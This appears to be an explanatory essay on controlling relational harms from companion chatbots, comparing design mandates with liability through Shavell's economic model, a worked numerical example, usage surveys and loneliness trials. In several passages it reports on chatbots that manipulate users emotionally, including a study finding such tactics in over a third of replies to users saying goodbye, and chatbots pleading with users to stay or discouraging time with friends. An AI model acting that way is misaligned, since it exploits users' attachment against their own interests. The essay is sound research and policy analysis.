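# Design Rules or Lawsuits: Controlling Relational Harms from Conversational AI

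## What are relational harms, and what are the two ways to control them?

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended conversations with people. It includes general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots, which companies sell, or users adopt, as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika charges for a relationship with a simulated companion. ChatGPT isn't sold as a companion, but a user who talks to it every night about a failing marriage is using it as one. As such conversations have become common, lawmakers, courts and scholars have had to ask what harm they do and how to control it. Governments can set requirements for how companies build chatbots before anyone is harmed, or courts can make companies pay afterwards.

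*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes the case of a Florida teenager who took his own life after months of intensive conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personas. His mother sued, alleging that the platform's design had contributed to his declining mental health. A contrasting, hypothetical case is a group of a thousand adults who talk to a companion chatbot most evenings and, as a result, each see friends one evening a month less than they otherwise would. Over a year the group loses twelve thousand evenings with other people, though none of them goes to hospital and quite possibly none notices the loss.

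The teenager's death is an acute harm, meaning a discrete, visible injury such as a suicide or a psychotic episode. The thousand adults suffer a relational harm, which arises from a user's ongoing relationship with a chatbot. An acute harm may grow out of a relational one, as the mother alleges, but it could also come from one dangerous answer to a first-time user. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, regard the suicides as only the most visible part of a much wider range of possible harms.

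Knox and colleagues use two comparisons to identify harm. They ask whether the user, or someone else, is worse off overall than in a world without the companion, and whether that person is worse off than in a world with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison matters more for law because it separates objections to a particular product from objections to companion chatbots in general. In their example, a chatbot that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people harms the user if a better-designed chatbot would not have had that effect, even if the user would have been lonely with no chatbot at all.

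### Dependence, displacement and loss

Relational harms come in three main kinds. One is dependence, which is continued use that the user finds hard to stop or would, on reflection, prefer to cut back. Knox and colleagues name as one possible cause design that serves what the user wants at the moment over what the user would want on reflection. Their example is handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. They also point out that human relationships end, if only through death, while a companion chatbot may last indefinitely. They reprint a Reddit post by a Replika user who stopped talking to the chatbot for a day, worried about what would become of it if the user could no longer log in. Other Replika users have described guilt at the thought of deleting an account.

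Surveys measure dependence only roughly. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed American children aged 9 to 17 who use AI, and 20% said a month without it would be hard. Among daily users, the share was 42%. But the question covered all uses of AI, including homework help, so the results don't distinguish children who dread writing essays alone from those who would miss AI as a friend.

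Displacement occurs when time spent with a chatbot replaces human contact. Because people's time is limited, this can happen even if the chatbot never discourages them from seeing others. In a May 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for social or personal purposes, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 11% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, while 59% preferred people. Only 6% said that the chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with others. These figures suggest that such discouragement is uncommon, but they don't measure how often chatbot use replaces human contact without it.

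Loss occurs when a company alters or withdraws a companion to which users have become attached. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model whose manner many users had grown fond of. Eom and colleagues write that users experienced both changes as grief. They class this distress as harm that has already occurred, and deepening dependence as a risk of harm. Loss is the easiest of the three kinds to identify because it follows from a company decision on a known date. It also complicates regulation, because a safety measure can cause it. In late 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from its chatbots, which meant a loss for teenagers already attached to one. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes the announcement as a rare admission within the industry that attachment itself can create risk.

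### How many people use chatbots this way

Estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for companionship vary several-fold with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's figure is 27% of adult internet users, but it includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. A fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of online adults and close to Pew's 4%. Together, the surveys suggest that around one American adult in twenty, or more than ten million people, uses a chatbot for company.

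Surveys of young people find higher shares, and their results vary more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of 1,458 American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, though only 5% of all the children surveyed would turn to a chatbot first for that. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, found that nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students use chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when stressed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States, and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault reports in *Massive New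 Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

Several of these surveys also found that lonelier or more distressed young people use chatbots for comfort more, but none can show whether the loneliness or distress came before the chatbot use.

### Design mandates and liability

An ex ante (Latin for "beforehand") design mandate is a law that, like a building code, sets requirements for how companies build or run a product before anyone is hurt. A legislature or agency writes the requirements, covered companies must comply from a set date, and those that don't face a penalty even if no user was harmed. New York, for example, already requires companion chatbot services to disclose that they are not human and to show crisis-hotline information when a user indicates self-harm.

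Under ex post ("after the fact") liability, a court makes a company pay for harm that has already happened. The injured person or their family sues the company for damages, which is money meant to make up for the loss. A company that expects to pay for injuries also has a reason to prevent them. That reason is stronger when the company is more likely to be sued and lose.

Liability comes in three main forms, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with users to stay every time they try to log off, and after a year one user has stopped seeing friends.

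- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The user must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused a loss for which the law allows payment. The argument would be about conduct: whether anyone tested the pleas, and what the company did when complaints came in.

- Strict liability requires payment for harm even from a company that took every reasonable care. Courts have traditionally kept it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. If it applied here, the care the company took would not matter, and the dispute would be over whether the chatbot caused the isolation.

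- Product liability falls on those who sell defective products. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, so that every unit has it, as opposed to a fault in how the factory made one unit. Many American courts look for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, and some ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The user would argue that the chatbot could have worked as well without the pleas. Failure to warn is a separate claim: that the seller knew or should have known of a risk and did not tell users about it.

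In product liability, the usual tests for design and warnings depend on what was reasonable, which brings them close to negligence, even though lawyers often describe product liability as a type of strict liability. Looking for a reasonable alternative design is also much like the comparison Knox and colleagues make with a more responsibly designed companion.

Product liability law covers products, and a chatbot fits that category only loosely. Clare Huntington, a family-law scholar at Columbia, says it is a mistake to start by treating AI only as a product or only as a service, because users experience a relationship. Huntington also faults the early mandates, arguing that disclosure rules guard against people mistaking a chatbot for a human, while the bigger danger is that people become attached to it knowing what it is.

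The choice between design mandates and after-the-fact liability is separate from the choice of who enforces them. A state attorney general, the chief lawyer of a state government, can sue a company under consumer protection law for things it has already done, so government as well as private parties can enforce liability. A legislature can also attach a private right of action to a design mandate, which lets individuals sue over a violation instead of waiting for officials to act.

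### Why these harms fit the law badly

Relational harms are diffuse, delayed, intangible, partly caused by users' own choices, and mixed with benefits. Each of these features creates problems for design rules, lawsuits, or both.

Diffuse harms are hard to address through lawsuits. Each of the thousand adults has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, so the company can do a large amount of damage and face no claim. A class action is meant to solve this problem by pooling many small claims into one case, but it works best when everyone suffered the same loss in the same way, and friendships fade in different ways. An attorney general can sue without any user coming forward, but the state would still have to show that something had gone wrong, and users may not say so. When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults about the effect of chatbots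 on their relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. That may be true, but we would also expect this answer from people whose losses are too small to notice.

Delay weakens lawsuits because evidence ages, deadlines for suing pass, and the company may have replaced the model several times before a user recognises the problem. Delay is also a problem for mandates, because lawmakers prefer to protect groups they can name in advance, such as children. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that companion chatbots create "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop through the interaction and cannot be fully specified beforehand. An adult who signs up in good health and becomes dependent eight months later belongs to no protected group.

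The harm is intangible and leaves no hospital bill or repair invoice. A court that accepts that a user lost a year of friendships must still put a monetary value on the loss, and a regulator must weigh that loss against the cost of changing the product.

Companies' most natural defence is that users choose to open the app, return to it and often shape what they find there. In Elon University's survey, 28% had told the chatbot how to treat them. In much of the United States, a court can reduce an award by the injured person's share of the blame. Eom and colleagues object that this reasoning makes users responsible for keeping their distance from a product that companies built to bring them close. They interviewed 20 long-term users, recruited on Reddit and probably more reflective than most. These users knew the risks and carried on, managing them alone. Companies make choices too. Columbia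 University reports that a team led by the Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas examined 1,200 chatbot replies to users saying goodbye and found emotionally manipulative tactics in more than a third.

Conversational AI also has benefits, often for the same people it harms. Of Elon University's companion users, 77% said that they often or sometimes feel better after talking with AI, while 16% feel worse. Teo and colleagues note evidence that chatbots ease loneliness and may in some cases have helped to prevent suicide. People who feel better after each conversation may still be dependent, but courts and regulators cannot dismiss the benefit. One respondent to the Elon survey reported being very isolated because of ill health and relying on AI for social needs. A rule that made chatbots colder or rationed their use might help some of the thousand adults return to their friends, but it would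 leave this person with less company.

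## What does economics say about choosing between rules and lawsuits?

Economists who study accidents look for the level of care that minimizes the total of what companies spend on care and the harm that still happens. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. With no care, the accident has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best even though high care would prevent more accidents, because the extra 3 spent on high care would reduce expected losses by only 2.

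For chatbots, the cost of care includes any company or comfort that users lose when a provider makes its product safer.

Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that if customers understood a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a riskier one, so companies would make it safer even without the threat of lawsuits. This incentive fails for relational harms, because someone who hasn't noticed a friendship fading can't factor that loss into what they will pay for a subscription. That is an economic reason for some kind of legal intervention, but it doesn't show which kind is best.

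### Shavell's four determinants

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of this choice. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) bases it on four factors: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it causes, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability often has an advantage over rules because companies know more than regulators about their own activities. A rule is only as good as the regulator's information about which precautions work and what they cost. Under liability, the company chooses the precautions, and a court examines the harm only after it has happened. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in a back garden. No agency could know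 much about the chance that the tree will hit a neighbour's garage. But agencies do know how to pasteurise milk, and for some medical and environmental risks they may have experts that companies lack. A chatbot company seems to have a large advantage because it holds the conversation logs and can compare two versions of its product on many users at once. But a company that never expects to pay damages for users' loneliness has little reason to measure it.

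Rules can have an advantage over lawsuits when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay for the harm it causes. A company with $2 million has no more reason to fear a $10 million judgment than a $2 million one. A design mandate avoids this problem because the company must take the precaution before it may operate, however little it owns.

Liability also deters less when a lawsuit is unlikely. Shavell lists three reasons why victims may not sue: the harm is hard to trace to its source, it appears only after a long time, or it is too dispersed for any single victim to find a case worthwhile. His examples in the 1983 paper are carcinogens and pollution, but relational harms fit the description too.

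It is less clear whether rules or lawsuits cost less to administer. In principle, liability has the advantage, because courts and lawyers cost nothing until someone is hurt, while regulators must check companies that would never have hurt anyone. But each case is expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Victims also compare only their own costs with their own award, and ignore the deterrent effect of suing. Shavell gives the example of a harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends one percent of the harm's value on preventing it. If a lawsuit would cost more than the harm, nobody sues and the injurer does nothing, even though a credible threat of suits would have prevented the harm without any suit taking place.

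Shavell argues that societies have, roughly speaking, chosen well by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Companion chatbots don't fit neatly into this scheme. Their harms are as hard to sue over as pollution, which favors regulation. But the companies hold much of the knowledge about those harms, as a tree's owner does about the tree, which favors liability. Deciding which consideration matters more requires a way to compare their sizes.

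### The model

Shavell's 1983 paper provides one. It uses five quantities:

- x is what a company spends on care.
- p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before.
- h is the harm if an accident happens. It differs between companies, and each company knows its own.
- q is the probability of liability, the chance that a company that causes harm faces a suit and has to pay. (Shavell assumes that every suit succeeds, so q is simply the chance of a suit. Where courts may reject the claim, q has to cover both.)
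- y is the company's assets.

The socially best level of care, which economists call "first-best", minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level, another dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The level is higher for companies that could do more damage.

A company facing liability minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, while society would minimise x + p(x)·h. The company therefore behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is, unless q is 1 and its assets cover the harm. This weakened reason to take care is called a diluted incentive.

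The regulator knows the spread of h across the industry but not each company's h, so it sets one standard, s, for all companies, chosen to minimise s + p(s) × (average h). That standard suits a company that poses the average risk but is too strict for safer companies and too lenient for more dangerous ones.

Liability therefore tends to make companies take too little care, but the care they take varies with their risk. A uniform standard requires the right level of care on average but ignores differences between companies. Shavell proves that the standard is better if q or y is low enough, or if companies are similar enough, and that liability is better otherwise.

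In Shavell's numerical example, liability can do better than a uniform standard even when companies' limited assets and the chance of escaping suit weaken it considerably. The probability of an accident is e^(−0.1x), where x is the dollars a company spends on precautions, and harm is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. Ideal spending ranges from about $69 for the safest company to $92 for the most dangerous, and the best uniform standard is $86.12. Liability does better than the standard when companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, and still does better at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard does better, because even the most dangerous company would spend only about $80 under liability.

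### A chatbot example

The same method works for chatbots. The numbers here are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose a provider's design might leave a large group of users dependent or isolated. If the provider spends x on care, the chance of this is p(x) = 0.1e^(−x), which is 10% with no spending and falls by nearly two-thirds with each additional million. Half of all providers are high-risk, perhaps because they sell companions to lonely people, and would cause harm of 1,000 if it happened. The other half are low-risk and would cause harm of 100.

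At the first-best level of care, the marginal cost of care, 1, equals the expected harm that one more unit of care prevents, 0.1e^(−x)h. This gives x = ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm. The high-risk provider should spend ln(100) = 4.61 and the low-risk provider ln(10) = 2.30. Each then leaves an expected harm of 1, so total costs are 5.61 and 3.30, or 4.45 on average.

If companies have ample assets but pay for only one harm in ten (q = 0.1), each replaces h with 0.1h and spends ln(0.01h). The high-risk provider spends ln(10) = 2.30 and the low-risk one spends ln(1) = 0. At these spending levels, the high-risk provider has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and the low-risk one has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, so each leaves an expected harm of 10.

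If companies also have assets of only 50, the expected payment after an accident is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for either type. The formula then gives ln(0.5), which is negative, so both types spend nothing.

The regulator knows only the average harm, 550, and sets a standard of ln(55) = 4.01. This cuts the chance of harm to 0.18% for every provider. The expected harm is then 1.82 from the high-risk provider and 0.18 from the low-risk one.

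| Arrangement | Care, high-risk provider | Care, low-risk provider | Average total cost | Excess over first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 4.61 | 2.30 | 4.45 | 0 |
| Liability, q = 0.1, ample assets | 2.30 | 0 | 11.15 | 6.70 |
| Liability, q = 0.1, assets of 50 | 0 | 0 | 55.00 | 50.55 |
| Uniform standard | 4.01 | 4.01 | 5.01 | 0.55 |
| Liability, q = 0.41, ample assets | 3.71 | 1.41 | 5.00 | 0.55 |

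The last row shows the break-even point. For any q between 0.1 and 1, a provider with ample assets spends −ln(q) less on care than the first-best level, which leaves an expected harm of 1/q instead of 1. Its excess cost is therefore ln(q) + 1/q − 1, which equals the uniform standard's 0.55 when q is about 0.41. Liability is better than the uniform standard only if victims recover more often than that.

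The standard does well in this example because requiring too much care does less damage than allowing too little. Forcing the low-risk provider to spend 4.01 wastes some money, but no more than the cost of complying with the rule, while the harm from a provider that takes no care has no such limit. The break-even point of 0.41 depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it is not an estimate for real companies.

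The model also assumes that courts measure h correctly after the harm occurs. If courts found for every victim but awarded only a tenth of the true loss, a company with ample assets would expect to pay the same amount as if courts made full awards in a tenth of cases (q = 0.1). Undervaluing lost friendships therefore weakens the incentive to prevent harm in the same way as a shortage of lawsuits.

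### Whether the required care works

The case for the standard depends on the model's assumption that a dollar a regulator orders a company to spend reduces p(x) exactly as much as a dollar the company chooses to spend. If the mandated feature instead does nothing, like a disclaimer that users click past, average total cost is 4.01 for the feature plus 55 in expected harm, which is worse than having no law.

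A mandate may also be only partly effective. If mandated spending were about half as effective per dollar as well-chosen spending, the 4.01 standard would do no better than liability at q = 0.1. But for companies with assets of 50, the standard would be worth having even if it were only a fiftieth as effective, because they would otherwise take no care. A mandate of doubtful effectiveness is therefore easier to justify when defendants have few assets. Huntington raises this kind of doubt about disclosure rules, arguing that the mandated care doesn't reduce the harm.

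Liability moves the task of finding out what works from the regulator to the company, which has to find effective precautions or pay damages. That is an improvement if the company is better than the regulator at finding them and expects to be caught if it doesn't try.

### Raising damages

If victims recover only one time in ten, courts could award ten times the harm. Shavell's 2008 article gives the general rule that damages should rise from the harm, h, to h/q, where q is the probability that victims recover. The expected payment is then q × h/q = h, which restores the full incentive to prevent harm. American courts can do this with punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's loss.

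In the chatbot example, damages would rise to 10,000 for the high-risk provider and 1,000 for the low-risk one. With ample assets, both would spend the first-best amounts. With assets of 50, nothing changes, because a company that can't pay 100 would lose no more if it owed 1,000. With assets of 2,000, the low-risk provider would take full care, but the high-risk provider would act as though the harm were 200 and spend 3.00 instead of 4.61. In general, the remedy works fully only if y is at least h/q, so the less often victims sue, the more assets the company needs.

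Multiplying damages also has practical problems. A court would have to estimate q, which requires knowing how many harmed users never came forward. Larger awards would make more cases worth bringing, which would raise q and lower the right multiplier. Shavell warns that when courts may wrongly find a careful company negligent, inflated damages can lead companies to take excessive care.

### When using both beats using one

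Under joint use, a company must meet the standard and is also liable for harm, so its level of care is the higher of the standard and the level it would choose for fear of lawsuits. In the break-even case, with q = 0.41 and ample assets, a standard of 2.30 raises the low-risk provider's spending from 1.41 to its ideal level. The high-risk provider spends 3.71 because of liability. The average excess cost is 0.27, half of what it is under either tool alone.

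The best standard in this case is lower than it would be without liability. A regulator working alone has to hold everyone to 4.01 to restrain the dangerous providers, but when liability already restrains them, a high standard mostly burdens the safe ones. Shavell finds the same pattern in the 1983 example. The best standard alongside liability is $70 when assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90%, and $76 when they are $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, it returns to $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no company goes beyond the rule.

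A modest standard is therefore justified only when liability is strong enough to make dangerous providers take more care than the standard requires. In the chatbot example, combining a modest standard with liability is better than using the 4.01 standard alone if q is above about 0.30. Below that, a legislature that set a low standard and relied on the courts to deal with dangerous providers would be making a mistake. If q were 1 and providers had ample assets, liability alone would be best, since every provider would choose its ideal level of care.

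In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), Patrick Schmitz, an economist then at Bonn, objects that Shavell's result depends on courts never correcting damages for the lawsuits that victims don't bring. Schmitz assumes that courts do correct for them by awarding h/q, the harm divided by the probability of a lawsuit. If all companies are equally wealthy, combining liability with regulation then never helps. Liability alone is best above a certain level of wealth, and regulation alone is best below it.

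Using a rule and liability together becomes worthwhile again when companies' wealth varies, because the rule controls the poor companies while liability controls the rich ones. Suppose that half the providers of each type in the chatbot example have assets of 50 and the other half can pay any judgment. With damages at h/q, liability alone has an average excess cost of about 25, because the poor half take no care. The 4.01 standard alone has an excess cost of 0.55. Combining liability with a standard of 3.69 lowers this to 0.46, a small gain. An industry with both technology giants and small start-ups might see such a gain, though Schmitz points out that it disappears if regulators can set different standards for rich and poor companies.

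Regulators may also know something that companies don't. Shavell extends the model so that harm has one component that only the company can observe and another that only the regulator can. If companies underestimate the regulator's component, liability alone produces too little care, even from companies that fully expect to be sued. In the numerical version, the best standard alongside liability is $70 when the hidden component matches what companies expect and $81 when it is higher. When it is lower, the best standard is zero, because companies already take more than enough care. An agency that collected complaints from users of many chatbots might discover a risk that no single provider had recognised. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't just tell companies about the risk, because technical information is sometimes hard to convey. Where it can, publishing the evidence would achieve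 some of what a rule would.

### Uncertain standards of care

Shavell's calculations use strict liability, but claims about chatbot design will often depend on whether the company took reasonable care. If a company knows exactly how much care a court will require, a negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because a company that falls just short of the standard risks paying for the whole harm, while one that meets it pays nothing. In the chatbot example with ample assets, meeting the standard becomes cheaper than ignoring it once q passes about 0.37, and both types of provider then take first-best care.

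Nobody yet knows how much care courts will require of companies that make companion chatbots. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 1990, examine what a company does when it has to guess. It chooses the level of care x that minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) the expected harm, and R(x) the chance that a court will judge its care inadequate. Extra care reduces the harm, which matters to the company only to the extent that it expects to be held liable, and also makes it less likely to be found liable.

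Whether the threat of lawsuits leads a company to take too little care or too much depends on how uncertain the court's standard is. A company with little idea of what a court will require takes too little, because a bit more care barely changes its odds of being held liable. If it knows roughly what the court will require, a bit more care greatly improves its odds, so it takes too much. Kolstad and colleagues offer genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. Chatbots in 2026 are closer to genetic engineering in 1987, which suggests too little care. However, a company that expects courts to demand far more than the ideal level of care will take too much, and some companies may well expect that after a well-publicised teenage death.

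A minimum safety standard helps when companies would otherwise take too little care. In one economic model, a company assumes that no court will accept less than the regulatory minimum, so it raises its estimate of how much care courts will require and takes more care than the rule demands. The best minimum is therefore below the ideal level of care. When companies already take too much care, any binding minimum makes matters worse.

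In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1998), Christian Ewerhart and Schmitz correct a mistake in Kolstad and colleagues' proof. The proof multiplied the chance of liability by the average harm across all cases, but the formula needs the average harm in the cases where the company is liable. That average can be higher, because in the model the facts that come out in court determine both the harm and the standard. Ewerhart and Schmitz show that the original equation still holds if courts award the harm expected beforehand instead of the harm that occurred, and if the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the facts that emerge in court. They call these assumptions mild, but the first is some distance from ordinary practice, in which a court tries to value what the particular plaintiff lost.

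Schmitz's later paper makes the more damaging point that, in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, the regulator could reach the ideal outcome alone by setting the standard at the ideal level. The model therefore can't explain why anyone would want liability. It is better read as an account of how a rule can offset the unpredictability of courts than as a case for combining rules with liability.

Unpredictable court rulings can also keep useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that the risk of mistaken verdicts discourages companies from entering a market and from innovating. They suggest setting safety standards in advance. Complying with these standards would block lawsuits entirely in some situations and only reduce penalties in others. Shavell, by contrast, treats the regulatory standard as a minimum, so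 companies that meet it can still be held liable. The disagreement is over whether careless providers or missing services cause the larger loss, and the loss from missing services can't be ignored, given the benefits that many companion users report.

Negligence also doesn't control how much of an activity goes on. A company that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so liability gives it no reason to limit its scale. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too. The difference could matter a good deal for chatbots if harm grows with hours of use, because under negligence a provider with a reasonable design would profit from every additional hour without paying for the added harm.

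### Users who protect themselves

Like the company, users can prevent harm, by talking to the chatbot less or keeping up other friendships. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) studies cases where precautions by either side would be enough and the victim would be compensated for only part of the loss, as with death or serious injury. Liability can then lead to more than one stable outcome, some of them inefficient. Victims who don't expect full compensation have a reason to take precautions, and once they do, the injurer has less reason to. The burden can end up on the party for whom prevention is more expensive.

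In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019), the same two economists consider victims who can change their exposure to a risk. They find that negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is partial, and that adding a safety rule may be better. The rule can make a higher and more efficient standard of negligence workable. It should be set below that standard, so that breaking the rule counts as negligence but obeying it isn't a complete defence.

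Relational harms fit the assumption of partial compensation, because money can't fully replace a year of lost friendships. The long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed also seem to resemble victims who take precautions in place of the injurer. The assumption that victims control their own behavior fits less well, because a user who is already dependent may not be able to cut down at will. To that extent, the user's precautions can't substitute for a safer design.

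### Charging before the harm or after it

Lawmakers could also put a price on risk before harm occurs. The legal scholar Brian Galle defends this kind of early intervention in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015). He argues that scholars have favoured after-the-fact penalties because governments know more once the harm has occurred, and have paid too little attention to the drawbacks of waiting. In a 2016 reply in the same law review, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, the law professor Kyle Logue agrees with much of Galle's argument but denies that scholars ever reached a consensus in favour of after-the-fact penalties.

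Both accept that companies with few assets are a serious problem for liability. Logue's example is a product with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 per unit, but a company with $2 million in assets counts only $20 of it. A $100 tax on each unit would make the company face the full cost, provided it can afford the tax. Governments could in theory tax companion chatbots this way, but they would have to estimate the harm per user before observing it.

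Galle adds two problems that don't depend on a company's wealth. Managers may expect to leave before the company is penalized, and industries may lobby the government to cancel the penalty. Both problems seem likely to be worse for harms that take years to appear. Logue concedes the first problem but thinks the second is manageable if victims have a standing right to payment, as they do under workers' compensation. Logue argues that legislatures then don't have to vote for each penalty, and that the people who benefit will defend the system.

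They differ most over how much a regulator must know. Galle argues that even a little advance information helps a great deal. In Galle's simulation, sorting companies into three risk groups, with a separate price for each, cut losses to about a quarter of those under a single price. In the chatbot example, a regulator who could tell the two types of provider apart would set standards of 4.61 and 2.30 and eliminate the excess cost of 0.55. Logue replies that companies may get themselves placed in the wrong group. A companion service, for example, could pass as low-risk by describing itself as a general assistant. If every high-risk provider passed as low-risk and had to spend only 2.30, the average excess cost would be 3.35, about six times that of the uniform standard.

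Logue proposes requiring companies to carry liability insurance. Insurers already sort customers into risk groups, and they turn the threat of a future judgment into a premium that the company pays now, which even a short-sighted manager will notice. Logue admits that insurers seek profit and have no duty to minimise harm, and that when none of them will cover a company, the requirement works as a ban. Shavell adds that premiums reward care only if the insurer can observe it.

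A more basic difficulty with relational harms is that insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, so they will charge nothing for harm over which nobody sues. In the chatbot example, full insurance would cut the average excess cost for providers with assets of 50 from 50.55 to 6.70, the same as for solvent companies when q is 0.1. Eliminating the remaining excess cost through the courts would require damages of h/q, and the high-risk provider would then need cover of 10,000 for a harm of 1,000.

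## Can attachment and isolation be measured?

In the economic model, harm is a number, h, which a court can observe after an accident and a regulator can at least average across companies. For relational harms, that number has to come from psychological research. Researchers can measure loneliness and attachment to chatbots in large groups of people, and since 2025 they have published several randomised trials. Most of the effects are small, and the results vary with study length, question wording and what the comparison group does instead.

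### What the scales cover

Most studies use questionnaires to measure some mix of loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that measured all four.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Range |
|---|---|---|
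| Loneliness | How often the person feels isolated or short of company | 1–4 |
| Contact with people | How many relatives and friends the person hears from and can turn to | 0–5 |
| Emotional dependence | Distress when parted from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it | 1–5 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of the person's life | 1–5 |

According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the wider project, the researchers registered their questions about these outcomes before the trial began. This makes it harder to single out the measure with the most striking result afterwards.

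The loneliness questions come from the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) used the full 20-statement version, which includes "I am no longer close to anyone" and a statement about being unhappy at how much one does alone. Other studies ask people to rate a single statement, such as "I feel lonely." The choice matters because a person's answer to the single statement can change within an hour, while losing all close relationships usually takes years.

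Researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations to compare results from different scales. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two-thirds of people normally score within one standard deviation of the average. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, enough to move the middle person in a line of 100 by about four places.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the measure, and people's reports of their own use can differ greatly from the record. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. Of those who shared their chat histories,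 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

Usage logs don't depend on users' memory, but they don't record the evenings a user would otherwise have spent with friends. Surveys can cover those evenings, but they can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the reasons people turned to it. Randomised trials can separate the two because chance decides who gets the chatbot. But they last only weeks, and volunteers who chat for pay may not behave like people who seek out a companion.

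### What trials have found

Chatbots reduce loneliness in experiments that measure it straight after a conversation. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, from the Bangkok business school Sasin, summarises several. In one, 15 minutes with a chatbot cut people's loneliness from about 34 to 27 on a 100-point scale. Talking with another person for 15 minutes had much the same effect, and sitting alone doing nothing made people lonelier. In another, people who talked to a companion every day felt less lonely throughout the week. Lonelier people gained more, but the relief was temporary unless they kept using the companion.

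The comparison group in the week-long experiment only filled in a short survey each day. Chatbots have done less well in trials that gave the comparison group something to do. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend," or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

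Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. That result counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial can't rule out a small effect.

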